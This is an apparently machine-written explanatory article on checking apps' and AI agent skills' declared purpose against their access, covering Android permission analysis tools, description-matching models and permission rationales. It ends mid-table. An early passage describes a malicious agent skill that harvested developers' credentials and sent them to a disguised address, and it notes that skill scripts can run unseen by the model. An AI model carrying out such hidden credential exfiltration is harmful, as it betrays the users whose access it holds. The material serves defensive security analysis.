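# Checking declared purpose against requested access in mobile apps and AI agent plugins

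## What purpose checks compare, on phones and in agent skills

A purpose check compares what a developer says a piece of software is for with the data, devices or commands that the software can reach. Researchers, security companies and app stores have run such checks on phone apps for about fifteen years. More recently, they have tried them on add-ons for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and running tools. In both cases, they look for access that the stated purpose does not explain.

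A flashlight app needs the phone's flash and little else. In *Flashlight apps on Google Play request up to 77 permissions each*, the antivirus maker Avast (2019) examined 937 flashlight apps that were or had been on Google's app store. Of these, 180 asked to read the user's contact list, 77 asked to record audio, and 262 requested 50 permissions or more. Such requests don't prove theft, but they do need explaining. Luis Corrons of Avast pointed to advertising, since the partners who help a developer earn money often get access to the data too.

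The counterpart for agents is the agent skill, a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. Suppose a skill's description promises to tidy the formatting of documents, but its script reads the user's credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other services. Hartmann describes a similar real case in *Agent Skills*, an article for the security company Mondoo. The publisher of "Flow Nexus" presented it as a workflow automation tool, but it searched the folders where developers keep login keys, gathered more credentials from the computer's settings, and sent them to an address disguised as an analytics service.

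The two cases look alike, but a checker has different evidence in each. The flashlight app's request appears in a list that anyone can read before installing. The formatting skill requested nothing, and a checker can learn what it does only by reading its script.

### Four quantities and the tests they make

*Declared purpose* is what a developer says an app or plugin does, in its description, metadata or stated reasons. *Requested access* is what the software formally asks to use, and *exercised access* is what the code or the agent reaches when it runs. Users also have their own expectations of an app such as a flashlight, and with an agent they have usually just typed out a task.

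Any of these comparisons can be based on the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated in 1975. It holds that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The principle doesn't specify who defines the job. A developer's description, the code and the user's request can each define it differently, so what counts as too much access depends on which pair is being compared.

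| Comparison | What counts as too much | Flashlight app that requests contacts and uploads them | Formatting skill that reads credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose and requested access | A request that the description does not explain | Fails | Nothing to test |
| Requested and exercised access | A permission that the code never uses | Passes | Nothing to test |
| Declared purpose and exercised access | An action that the description does not cover | Fails | Fails |
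| User's expectation and actual access | Access that would surprise the user | Fails | Fails |
| User's current request and exercised access | An action that the request does not authorize or the task does not need | Seldom applies | Fails if the user asked only for formatting |

Comparing requested permissions with an app's code is the easiest check to automate, because it requires no judgment about purpose. *NatiDroid* (2021), a tool for Android, collects the system functions that an app's code can reach, looks up the permissions those functions require, and flags any requested permission that none of them needs. This check would flag a flashlight app that requests access to contacts without using it, but not one that uploads every contact, because that app's code needs the permission.

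Comparing requests with the description catches both apps, but it requires a judgment about what a flashlight app is for. That judgment is often less obvious for other apps. *Security Analysis of Top-Ranked mHealth Fitness Apps* (2024) accepts that an app for runners may track location, but considers several separate location permissions excessive. Both tests check for *over-request*, which means asking for more access than the declared purpose or the code needs.

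Where there is no formal request, a checker can still compare the description with behaviour. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares the capabilities a skill's metadata declares with those present in its code and instructions. A capability found only in the code and instructions is an *under-declaration*, such as the formatting skill's reading of credentials, and one found only in the metadata is an *over-declaration*. Wu, Li and Liu regard under-declarations as more dangerous, since a skill that silently reads credentials can do more harm than one that never delivers a promised feature.

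An accurate description can still leave the user surprised. *Privacy Risk Assessment* (2017) works through a flashlight app that shows advertisements and collects location. Users do not expect a flashlight to collect location, so the app departs from their expectation even if its listing mentions the practice and its code uses the permission. (Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, gives a fuller account of which flows of data are appropriate.)

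Agent users constantly put their tasks into words, which phone users seldom do, so a skill's actions can be checked more narrowly, against the specific request. Wu, Wang and colleagues describe a skill that analyses code repositories. If a user asks for an analysis that includes details of the host computer and for a copy of the report at a remote address, collecting and sending those details is part of the task. If another user wants only a local summary of risky recent changes, the same skill exceeds the task by collecting and sending the host details.

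### How phone permissions work

Android attaches a named permission to each sensitive resource, such as the camera, the microphone or the location sensor. Chamseddine and Candea (2012), in *Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User*, put the number of permissions at 130 and described how the system worked at the time. The developer lists the permissions in the manifest, a file that ships with the app. At installation, Android displayed the list, and the user had to accept every permission or go without the app. Android then created a separate system account for the app and added it to one group per permission. When the app tried to open a network connection, the kernel, the core of the operating system, refused unless the app's account belonged to the Internet group.

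Since Android 6.0 (2015), installing an app no longer grants it the permissions that Android classes as "dangerous", such as access to contacts. The developer must still list these permissions in the manifest, but the app must also request them while it runs, and the user can refuse one and keep the app. In 2012, Apple controlled access on iOS largely by testing apps before they entered the store. Today iOS also asks the user for permission when an app first tries to access contacts, the camera or location, and it shows the reason the developer wrote.

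Permissions are useful to a checker because the operating system enforces them. An app cannot read contacts without the permission, so the manifest limits what the code can do with protected resources, and anyone can inspect that limit in advance. The limit is often much looser than the app needs. A weather app may need data from a single server, but Chamseddine and Candea pointed out that its developer could request only full Internet access. An app with no network features of its own needed the same permission once its developer added an advertising library. Some excess access therefore comes from the set of permissions available, and even a careful developer cannot remove it.

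### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. A skill's folder must contain a file named SKILL.md. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires this file to open with metadata that includes a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters, covering what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields include the licence and the system packages the skill needs. Instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on their form. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

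An agent loads all this in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens. It opens the reference files and runs the scripts only if the task requires them.

Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a page of product documentation, illustrates these steps with a PDF skill. A user asks Claude to extract the text of a PDF and summarize it. The skill's description mentions PDF files, so Claude reads SKILL.md, which refers to a separate guide for filling in forms. This task involves no form, so Claude doesn't open the guide. The folder also holds a script for filling in forms. If Claude ran it, only the script's output, not its code, would enter the model's context (the text the model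 works from).

Because of this staging, a skill's description not only helps a person decide whether to install it, as an app's does, but also determines when the agent uses the rest of the folder. The model can then run a script without having read its code. In the formatting skill, the line that opens the credentials file could run without the user or the model ever having seen it.

### Whose access a skill uses

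Other add-ons for agents are more clearly defined. GPT Actions are a feature of the customized versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI lets people build. The developer supplies a machine-readable description of a web service, and ChatGPT sends requests to that service, whose code runs on the developer's side. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) describes as a standard for connecting AI models to tools, data and applications. A checker can list the operations that a GPT Action or an MCP server offers and the inputs each one takes.

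A skill is mostly advice. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill describes how to reach a goal, and the language model picks the tool calls at run time. The same skill can lead to different calls with a different model, task or conversation. Reading the skill's folder therefore can't show what access the skill will use, even when every file in it is clear and accurate.

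A skill also does not normally bring access of its own. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installation as copying a folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. The skill then works inside the agent's existing session, with whatever command line, files, network and credentials that session already has. The paper stresses that installing a skill creates no new privilege. Installation instead lets the skill direct an agent that is already privileged.

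A skill's network access depends on the product that runs it. Through the Claude API, Anthropic runs skills in a container with no network access. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A script that sends credentials to a stranger would therefore fail in the container but could succeed in Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes how users and organizations can restrict Claude Code with rules, but they write those rules for the agent. The skills standard gives a skill's author no equivalent of the Android manifest. Its only permission-like field is allowed-tools, which Anthropic treats as a way to skip approval prompts, not as a limit on the available tools.

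Studies of phone apps, browser extensions and voice apps found developers asking for more access than they needed. Pandey and colleagues report the reverse for skills, where those that declare anything more often understate their access than overstate it. The difference in enforcement explains this reversal. An Android developer who forgets to request contacts soon notices that the app cannot read them, whereas a skill works just as well if its author leaves credentials out of the declaration.

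### The standard in late 2026

Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard in December 2025. On 22 October 2026 it donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had founded under the Linux Foundation the year before. The Agentic AI Foundation already housed the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) lists the standard's name, logo, web domain and GitHub organization as parts of the donation. By then more than 70 agent platforms had integrated skills, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Anthropic reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones, in the foundation's own post *Agent Skills*, attributes those figures to one registry, skills.sh.

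Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals. Anthropic proposed that they start with versioned releases, a formal process for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. At the handover the specification had no version number, as KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) noted, so a marketplace that wanted to require particular fields could not cite a numbered release. The proposed roadmap does not mention a permission vocabulary like Android's.

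### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score a check on examples that people have already labelled. Suppose reviewers have read 1,000 skills and found 50 that reach further than their purpose allows. An automated check flags 60 skills, and 40 of those flags are right. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 40/60, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the check finds: 40/50, or 0.80. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

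F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a check can't score well by flagging everything. A check that flagged all 1,000 skills would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10.

A check's precision and F1 depend on the share of over-privileged skills in the test set. Wu, Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.945 for their tool on 200 skills, half of them over-privileged. A hypothetical check that catches 95 of every 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 others would have a precision and F1 of 0.95 on an even mix. In a marketplace of 2,000 skills where one in twenty is over-privileged, the same check would flag 95 over-privileged skills and 95 others, so its precision would fall to 0.50 and its F1 to 0.66.

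The choice of comparison also matters because it determines the labels. If a flashlight app requests contacts and uploads them, a researcher who tests requests against purpose counts a flag as correct, while one who tests requests against code counts it as a false alarm. The two studies' F1 scores therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

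## Android permissions checked against code and app descriptions

NatiDroid's method of comparing the permissions an app requests with those its code needs goes back to 2011. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) built a tool called Stowaway to check whether Android developers followed least privilege. Comparing the two lists is easy, but working out which permissions the code needed was difficult because Google had never fully documented which permissions Android functions require.

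### Mapping functions to permissions

Apps reach a phone's hardware and data through Android's API, the set of functions the operating system offers to programs. Android 2.2, the version Felt and colleagues studied, had 134 permissions and 16,732 functions, including private ones. Google's documentation stated the permission requirements of only 78 functions, and the system behaved differently from the documentation for six of those.

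The team therefore worked out the requirements by experiment. They altered a copy of Android to log every permission check, then called the functions and read the log. Randoop, which generates tests by feeding the results of some functions into others, got 60% of the API to run without an error. The team's own generator, whose tests a person could edit, raised this to 85%. They then ran the tests for permission-checking functions with and without the permission. If a call failed without it and succeeded with it, the map entry for that function was correct. The finished map covered 1,259 functions that check a permission, sixteen times as many as the documentation did.

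Stowaway disassembles an app and collects the functions the app calls, the system databases it queries and the messages it exchanges with other apps. It then uses the map to find which permissions these require, and reports any other permission in the manifest as an over-request.

When the tool could not determine exactly which permissions an app needed, it usually counted the larger set. For instance, it could not determine whether an app read or changed a database, so it counted the permissions for both. It also counted permissions needed only by code that never runs. These choices reduce false alarms but miss some over-requests, and Felt and colleagues did not measure how many. A developer could hide an over-request from such a tool by adding a call that needs the permission but never runs.

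### How many apps over-requested, and why

Felt and colleagues ran Stowaway on 940 apps, most of them among the most popular free apps on Google's store in October 2010. They checked the results for 40 of the apps by hand. Stowaway flagged 42 permissions in 18 of these, and 39 of the flags, in 17 apps, were correct.

Stowaway flagged 323 of the other 900 apps, or 35.8%. Some of these flags are doubtful because of reflection, which lets a program call a function by a name that it may assemble only while running. Stowaway flagged 53% of the 105 apps whose reflective calls it could not resolve, compared with 32.7% of the remaining 795. The team estimated the true share among those 795 at 30.4%, after allowing for the error rate in the hand-checked sample.

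Among the apps that requested unnecessary permissions and whose calls Stowaway could resolve, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were mostly trying to follow least privilege but making mistakes.

The errors they traced support this. An app that needs a photo can have the phone's own camera app take it by sending a message, which Android calls an Intent. Only the camera app then needs the CAMERA permission, but many developers requested it for their own app too. Of the apps that requested CAMERA unnecessarily, 81% sent an Intent to the phone's camera app. Of the apps that requested INTERNET unnecessarily, 82% sent an Intent to open a page in the browser.

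Developers also confused permissions with similar names. ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE and ACCESS_WIFI_STATE apply to different functions, and 71% of the apps that unnecessarily requested ACCESS_WIFI_STATE did need ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE. Some developers copied wrong advice from message boards, while others left in permissions they had needed only for testing.

Some developers may have requested unused permissions deliberately. At the time, Android did not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so developers had a reason to request permissions before the app needed them. Code analysis can't distinguish this motive from a mistake, because both leave the same unused permission in the manifest.

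The map was also specific to Android 2.2, and later versions needed new ones. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (2025) describes a study that gathered 765 distinct permissions for Android 9 to 13 from Google's documentation. That count spans several versions, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 134, but it gives an idea of the work needed to keep a map current. *Bamboo* (2025) uses language models to discover which functions need which permissions.

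### WHYPER and the sentence about yoga

Stowaway would pass the flashlight app that uploads every contact. To catch it, a checker has to consider what the app is for. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) was the first attempt to automate this. The program looks for a sentence in the app's description that gives a reason for a permission. Qu and colleagues later introduced the term *description-to-permission fidelity* for how well an app's description explains the permissions the app requests.

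A keyword search would be simpler, but searching for "contact" can miss relevant sentences and match irrelevant ones. One app's description included the words "you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS". Pandita and colleagues counted this as an explanation for why the app would read the user's contacts, although the word "contact" does not appear. Another description included the words "contact me if there is a bad translation", which have nothing to do with the address book.

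WHYPER handles the yoga sentence in four steps:

1. It splits the description into sentences and runs a standard grammar parser on each. The parser identifies "you" as the subject of "share" and "yoga exercise" as its object, and it links "Email" with "SMS".
2. It converts the result into a tree, a simple form of first-order logic, in which things are the leaves and actions or relations connect them. Part of the tree amounts to share(you, yoga exercise). The phrase "your friends" adds a relation of possession, owned(you, friends).
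3. It takes the semantic graph for READ_CONTACTS, which lists the resources that the permission protects and the actions an app can perform on them. Pandita and colleagues derived these graphs from Android's API documentation. The documentation for contacts includes an item called "email", so email becomes a subordinate resource of contacts. Function names supply actions such as insert, update and delete.
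4. It searches the leaves of the tree for "contact" or a synonym. Finding none, it tries the subordinate resources and matches "email". It then moves up the tree from that leaf and compares each action with those the graph allows for email. WordNet, a database of word meanings, rates "share" as close to "send", so WHYPER marks the sentence as explaining the permission.

In the sentence about translations, "contact" is an action and not a leaf, so WHYPER finds no match.

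Pandita and colleagues tested the program on the descriptions of 581 apps, which contained 9,953 sentences. At least two people labelled each sentence by hand. The keyword figures below are calculated from the differences the paper reports between the two methods.

| Permission | WHYPER precision | WHYPER recall | Keyword precision | Keyword recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ_CONTACTS | 91.2% | 79.1% | 40.8% | 77.8% |
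| READ_CALENDAR | 83.7% | 85.1% | 44.4% | 83.6% |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 75.9% | 79.7% | 39.0% | 86.3% |

Across all three permissions, WHYPER had a precision of 82.8% and a recall of 81.5%. Its advantage over keyword search was almost entirely in precision. For contacts, WHYPER wrongly accepted 18 sentences, while the keyword search wrongly accepted 265. Overall, the keyword search missed no more sentences than WHYPER did. It would even have caught the yoga sentence, because its keywords for contacts included "email".

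These scores measure how well WHYPER finds explanations, not how well it finds over-requests. A wrongly accepted sentence can make an unexplained permission look explained and hide a possible over-request, while a missed sentence may cause a false alarm. Of the 581 descriptions, 109 contained at least one wrongly accepted sentence and 86 at least one missed sentence.

The program missed some sentences because API documentation uses programmers' vocabulary. One app invited users to "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle", but Android's documentation does not list blowing among the things one does with a microphone. When Pandita and colleagues added this pair and one other to the graph by hand, recall for RECORD_AUDIO rose from 6.6 points below the keyword search to 0.6 points above it. However, they had chosen the pairs after reading the missed sentences, so the gain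 is weak evidence of how the program would do on new descriptions.

Alecakir, Can and Sen (2021) point out in *Attention* that an app that shares something through another app does not need that app's permissions. If the yoga app hands the exercise to the phone's email program, the email program looks up the addresses. Requesting READ_CONTACTS would then be the same mistake that Felt and colleagues found among developers who requested CAMERA. WHYPER would accept the request because the description explains it, but Stowaway would flag it as unnecessary. Pandita and colleagues knew of this limit. They designed WHYPER to look for a possible need and left checking the actual need to tools such as Stowaway.

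### Learning the vocabulary from other apps

Qu and colleagues (2014) designed AutoCog to work without API documentation, because some permissions have no documentation from which to build a graph and WHYPER's procedure still required manual work. AutoCog learns which phrases go with which permissions from a large collection of app descriptions.

*Android Security Using NLP Techniques* (Sen and Can, 2021) explains how AutoCog links phrases in app descriptions to permissions. AutoCog extracts noun phrases from the descriptions and measures how closely they are related, using a technique that represents the meaning of a text through Wikipedia. It groups related phrases, finds those that correlate with a given permission, and then pairs each phrase with words that accompany it. For example, the pair "update" and "location" points to the permission for precise location.

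Given a new description, AutoCog extracts its pairs and compares them with the learned ones. A similarity above 0.67 counts as an explanation. If no sentence explains a requested permission, AutoCog raises an alert. It covers 11 permissions, against WHYPER's three:

- reading contacts, changing contacts and listing the user's accounts
- precise location and approximate location
- the camera, audio recording and the calendar
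- writing to external storage, changing system settings and starting when the phone starts

Sen and Can report that AutoCog performs much better than WHYPER, but they warn that it can learn relations that do not exist. A deeper weakness is that correlations show what developers usually request rather than what an app needs, so an over-request looks more normal as it becomes more common. If most quiz apps requested contacts to serve advertisements, a system that learned from them could treat the word "quiz" as an explanation for reading contacts.

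ACODE, a keyword-search system from Waseda University, uses code analysis to help select keywords from app descriptions, without any hand-labelled examples. According to Sen and Can, its results are comparable to WHYPER's. The keyword search in the WHYPER experiment may therefore have performed poorly largely because of its keyword list, which for contacts included words as general as "data", "number" and "name".

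### Neural models

Later systems replaced hand-built graphs and phrase lists with neural networks. AC-Net, which Feng and colleagues published in 2019, first learns numerical representations of words from app descriptions, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. A recurrent network then processes each sentence one word at a time, in both directions, and estimates the probability that the sentence explains a permission. *Understanding Privacy Awareness in Android App Descriptions Using Deep Learning* (Feichtner and Gruber, 2020) added a way to show which words and phrases influenced the model's output.

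Alecakir and colleagues added attention, which gives more weight to the words that matter most for the decision. They scored their model with ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sentence that explains the permission above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. For the contacts permission, their model scored 0.98 and AC-Net 0.97.

Such scores look nearly perfect partly because few sentences in a description explain any given permission, and most of the rest are easy to reject. In one test of 2,472 sentences, 87 explained the contacts permission. The model found 68 of them and wrongly accepted 53 others, for a recall of 0.78 and a precision of only 0.56.

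Of the 19 sentences that the model missed, Alecakir and colleagues attributed 12 to mistakes by the people who labelled AC-Net's data. Such mistakes can cause a model's correct answers to be counted as errors. One of these mistakes was labelling a sentence about buying furniture with Android Pay as a reason to read contacts. In the WHYPER data, they found that the labellers had accepted "This is a simple voice recorder" as an explanation for recording audio but rejected a sentence about a "high quality sound recorder".

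Alecakir and colleagues also built a model that reads the whole description, since a sentence may make sense only in context. They compared it with their sentence model on PR-AUC, a measure that summarizes precision across levels of recall and is harder to inflate when positive cases are rare. With the whole-description model, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for the calendar and from 0.74 to 0.80 for audio recording, but fell from 0.84 to 0.83 for contacts.

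*Quantifying Privacy Risk of Mobile Apps as Textual Entailment Using Language Models* (2025) frames the question more generally as textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The first text is the app's description, and the second is Google's short label for a permission, such as "record audio". Because the model reads both, it could in principle judge a permission introduced after it was trained. The study collected 216,711 apps in January 2023, and its labellers judged up to 600 requests for each of 38 permissions.

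The study's best result, a ROC-AUC of 0.82, came from DeBERTa, a language model trained on 33 permissions together. At the corresponding setting, the model accepted about 80% of legitimate requests and about 15% of illegitimate ones. Four language models performed about equally well, and most attempts to improve them had little effect or made them worse.

The scores of 0.98 and 0.82 come from different tasks, so the drop doesn't mean that models became worse at reading. In Alecakir and colleagues' work, the task was to decide whether a sentence mentions a use of the permission. In the 2025 study, it was to decide whether an app with a given description may reasonably request the permission, which is harder and closer to what a purpose check must determine. The 2025 study also included technical permissions, such as preventing the phone from sleeping, which descriptions seldom discuss.

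A store that relied on the 2025 model would get many false alarms. If 100 out of 1,000 permission requests were illegitimate, then at the study's error rates the model would flag about 85 of those and about 182 of the 900 legitimate requests, so roughly two out of three flags would be wrong.

### Unexplained permissions and abused ones

Developers often don't write down why an app needs a permission, so even a program that read descriptions perfectly would miss some reasons. Waseda University's study of 200,000 apps, with descriptions in English and Chinese, identified four main sources of the mismatch between descriptions and access. App-building services add permissions and code that an app does not need. Some prolific developers put the same unnecessary permissions into many apps. Descriptions tend to leave out secondary functions, and third-party libraries use sensitive data for their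 own purposes. A developer who uses such a service or library may not know about the access and so be unable to describe it.

In *Enhancing the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android Apps with Privacy Policy*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2018) introduced TAPVerifier to filter out false alerts. When AutoCog cannot match a permission to an app's description, TAPVerifier checks the app's privacy policy and code. It withdraws the alert if the policy mentions the data or the code never uses the permission. Yu and colleagues report that this removes up to 59.4% of the false alerts from earlier systems.

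One example from Yu and colleagues is Simply Yoga, whose description offers workouts of 20, 40 and 60 minutes and never mentions location. The app reads the phone's last known location and writes it to a log. AutoCog flags the app, but they class the alert as false because the developer's privacy policy lists location among the data it may collect.

That is reasonable for finding malware, which was their aim, but less convincing as a judgment about purpose. The policy discloses that the developer collects location but gives no reason why a yoga lesson needs it. Few users would learn about the collection from the policy, either. In a small survey by the same team, 21 of 31 people said they never read the privacy policy when downloading an app.

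In another of their cases, an app requested two location permissions without explaining them and never used either. Yu and colleagues also count this as a false alert, since the app does nothing with location. Felt and colleagues would count it as an over-request. They cared about unused permissions because an attacker who exploits a flaw in an app may gain whatever access the app holds.

An app can misuse a permission even when its description explains it. Pandita and colleagues describe a voice-notes app that also eavesdrops. Its description explains the microphone permission and its code uses it, so the app passes both comparisons. The permission lets the app record but does not limit when it records or what happens to the sound. A developer can also lie in the description. WHYPER does not try to detect lies, because Pandita and colleagues assume that a claim about an unexpected function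 will look out of place to readers.

An unexplained permission is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate an app than as proof of abuse. Sen and Can suggest using a quick check of descriptions to pick out suspicious apps, followed by slower analysis of their behaviour. But a store that examined only the flagged apps would miss abusive apps whose descriptions explain their permissions well. One way to investigate further is to compare an app's behaviour with that of apps that have similar descriptions, as the CHABADA system does.

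### What the permission system made possible

Both comparisons depended on Android's existing enforcement of permissions. Android runs most of its permission checks in a system process that the app cannot alter. These checks still apply to requests for protected data if a developer calls hidden functions or writes part of the app in another programming language.

This arrangement let Felt and colleagues build their map. Android had no central list of rules, but most of the checks scattered through its code called the same validation mechanism, so the team could record them by modifying that mechanism. Because Android enforced permissions, a checker could also start from the manifest and look only for excess permissions, without searching for access that the developer had failed to request.

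Android's fixed list of permissions let researchers who worked with app descriptions replace a vague question about purpose with a series of narrow ones. Labellers could ask whether a sentence gave a reason to record audio, and then compare their answers, without deciding everything that an app might properly do. WHYPER used Android's documentation to find words for each permission, and AutoCog used the manifests of thousands of apps to find which permissions accompanied which phrases in their descriptions.

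A permission list is less informative when its categories are broad. Pandita and colleagues did not expect their method to work for the Internet permission, because nearly every app uses the network. A description that mentions online features would explain the request but not show which servers receive the user's data.

Gaps in a permission map are easier to repair. All three false alarms in Stowaway's hand-checked sample came from apps that used a protected resource in a way the team had not anticipated. Two ran a system command, and the third displayed a web page that requested the phone's location. Android still required the permission in each case, so the team could test these methods and add them to the map.

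## Developers' stated reasons for permission requests

App descriptions often don't explain why the app needs a particular permission. Since Android 6.0, developers can also give the reason when the app asks for access, for example to the camera or contacts. They do this in a message called a *permission rationale*, usually shown just before Android's own dialog or after the user has refused.

A rationale is convenient for checking purpose because it concerns one request, so the checker doesn't have to search marketing text for the relevant sentence. But developers write rationales for users deciding whether to grant access, and usually want them to grant it, so a rationale may persuade users while giving a checker very little information.

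### What developers write

Liu, Leng and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Android Runtime-Permission Rationale Messages*, examined 83,244 apps that ran on Android 6.0 or later and requested at least one sensitive group of permissions. (Android asks users about groups. The phone group, for example, covers reading the phone's status, reading the call log and making calls.)

Android developers normally keep the fixed text of an app's screens in a file called strings.xml. Liu and colleagues searched these files for 18 keywords, such as "permission" and "rationale". They then trained a neural network for each of eight permission groups to pick out the sentences about that group. In hand-checked samples, the networks' false positive rate averaged 5.1% and their false negative rate 6.8%. They found 115,558 rationales, though some may never have been shown to users, because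 an app need not display everything in the file.

Of the apps, 23.8% gave a rationale for at least one of their permission requests. Among the 500 most popular apps in each store category, the share was 33.9%. Developers explained the camera permission most often, in 25.6% of the apps that requested it, and the phone permission group least often, in 6.7%.

Google advises developers to explain requests whose purpose is not obvious. To test whether developers follow this advice, Liu and colleagues assumed that a permission's purpose is more obvious in the kinds of app that commonly request it. Among camera apps, for example, 71.4% requested the camera and 27.0% requested location. For four of the six permission groups they could test, developers explained a permission more often in the store categories where it was common. So rationales tend to be missing for unusual requests, which are the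 ones a checker would most want explained.

Many rationales merely restated Android's standard permission message, with the share ranging from 23% to 77% depending on the permission group. Rationales for phone and contacts permissions were rare but the most likely to be specific. One radio app, for example, asked for the phone permission to pause the radio during incoming calls.

Rationales mostly cover requests that the app's description leaves unexplained. Liu and colleagues ran WHYPER on the descriptions of apps that requested contacts or the microphone. Only 394 of the 2,607 apps with a rationale for contacts also explained the permission in their description, as did 245 of the 2,152 with a rationale for the microphone. WHYPER misses some explanations, so the true overlap is probably larger. Developers who wrote a rationale for contacts or location were slightly more likely to explain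 the permission in the description too (correlations of 0.12 and 0.15). There was no significant correlation for the microphone.

### Reasons that contradict the request

Liu and colleagues could not observe a developer's true purpose, so they looked for rationales that conflicted with the app's list of permissions. In each of three permission groups, they identified a basic permission that about 90% of apps requesting any permission in the group asked for. In the phone group, the basic permission was to read the phone's status, which an app needs to detect an incoming call.

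The paper counts two kinds of error. In an under-declaration, the rationales mention only the basic permission, but the app also requests others in the group. In an over-declaration, the app requests only the basic permission, but a rationale mentions another. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Permission group | Apps with under-declarations | Apps with over-declarations | Share of apps with a rationale for the group |
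|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 139 | 37 | 8.5% |
| Contacts | 93 | 76 | 6.5% |
| Location | 9 | 3 | 0.2% |

Many of the phone errors came from FM radio apps. Their developers mentioned only pausing for incoming calls, but the apps also requested permission to make calls. A user who agreed to let the app pause for incoming calls also allowed it to make calls. Few users would have noticed. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* that only 6.1% of the people they surveyed could correctly work out from the system's own messages what permission groups cover.

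Over-declaration, where a rationale describes more access than the app needs, can hurt the developer. If a music app's rationale mentions making calls when the app only needs to detect them, a worried user may refuse permission, and the music will then keep playing during calls.

These counts are lower bounds. The count for location is low partly because most location rationales did not specify whether the app wanted the user's precise or approximate position, so they could not conflict with the request. A store that penalized only wrong rationales would give developers a reason to write vaguer ones.

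The test also doesn't cover what the app does with its access. A radio app that requested access only to the phone's status would pass even if it sent the phone's identifier to an advertiser.

Developers may give a wrong reason for a permission request without intending to deceive. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid, 2023) found that developers sometimes requested several permissions because they were confused about what a permission covered or what a third-party library required. Developers who do not understand a request are unlikely to explain it correctly.

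### Timing and explanation

In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) studied how rationales affect users' decisions. They first ran popular Android apps automatically and captured 2,569 permission requests from 2,071 apps. About 70% of the requests came before the user had tried the relevant feature, though this figure is probably too high because the tool reached an app's opening screens more easily than its later ones. Rationales accompanied 16% of the requests. About half of them gave a real reason, while the others only told users that the app needed the permission, for example to "function properly".

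The team then built interactive copies of 30 apps, each in four versions. The app asked for a permission either upfront or in context (when the user reached the feature that needed it), with or without a rationale. Each of 473 online participants tried four apps, one in each version, and said whether they would grant the permission. Every rationale stated that the app "requires access to" some resource and then gave a purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops.

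Participants granted 74% of upfront requests without a rationale and 92% of requests made in context with one. The paper reports the separate effects as odds ratios. The odds of a grant are the probability of granting divided by the probability of refusing. Asking in context multiplied these odds by 1.48, and adding a rationale multiplied them by 2.73. Starting from 74%, the two together give:

0.74 / 0.26 ≈ 2.85

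2.85 × 1.48 × 2.73 ≈ 11.5

11.5 / (1 + 11.5) ≈ 0.92

By the same calculation, timing alone would raise the grant rate from 74% to about 81%, and a rationale alone to about 89%.

Timing and rationales did not significantly change each other's effect on the odds that participants granted a permission. They did interact in how well informed participants felt. On a seven-point scale, a rationale raised this score by 0.66 points for upfront requests but only 0.29 for requests in context. Asking in context made participants feel better informed only when there was no rationale. A plausible reason is that someone who has just tapped a button to scan a document can already guess why the app is requesting camera access.

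A rationale can make users feel informed without accurately informing them. For each rationale, the researchers ran the app, examined its code and description, and chose a reasonable purpose. Participants therefore saw no false reasons, so the experiment could not show whether they would have noticed one.

Two other results suggest that many would not. When the researchers asked participants what a rationale had said, 45% of the answers were unrelated to it. 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had provided the rationale, although developers write these messages. A user who makes that mistake has some reason to assume Google or Apple has checked the message.

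### How wording changes decisions

In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested which parts of a rationale affect users' decisions. They combined phrases from real Android apps into 320 messages. Each of 960 participants saw four messages, about the camera, location, microphone and storage, and decided whether to allow each request.

| Change to the message | Effect on the odds of allowing | Effect on feeling informed (seven-point scale) |
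|---|---|---|
| A specific purpose, such as scanning documents, instead of "to work correctly" | × 1.12, not significant | +0.16 |
| A guarantee that the developer does not collect personal data or transfer it outside the phone | × 1.43 | +0.24 |
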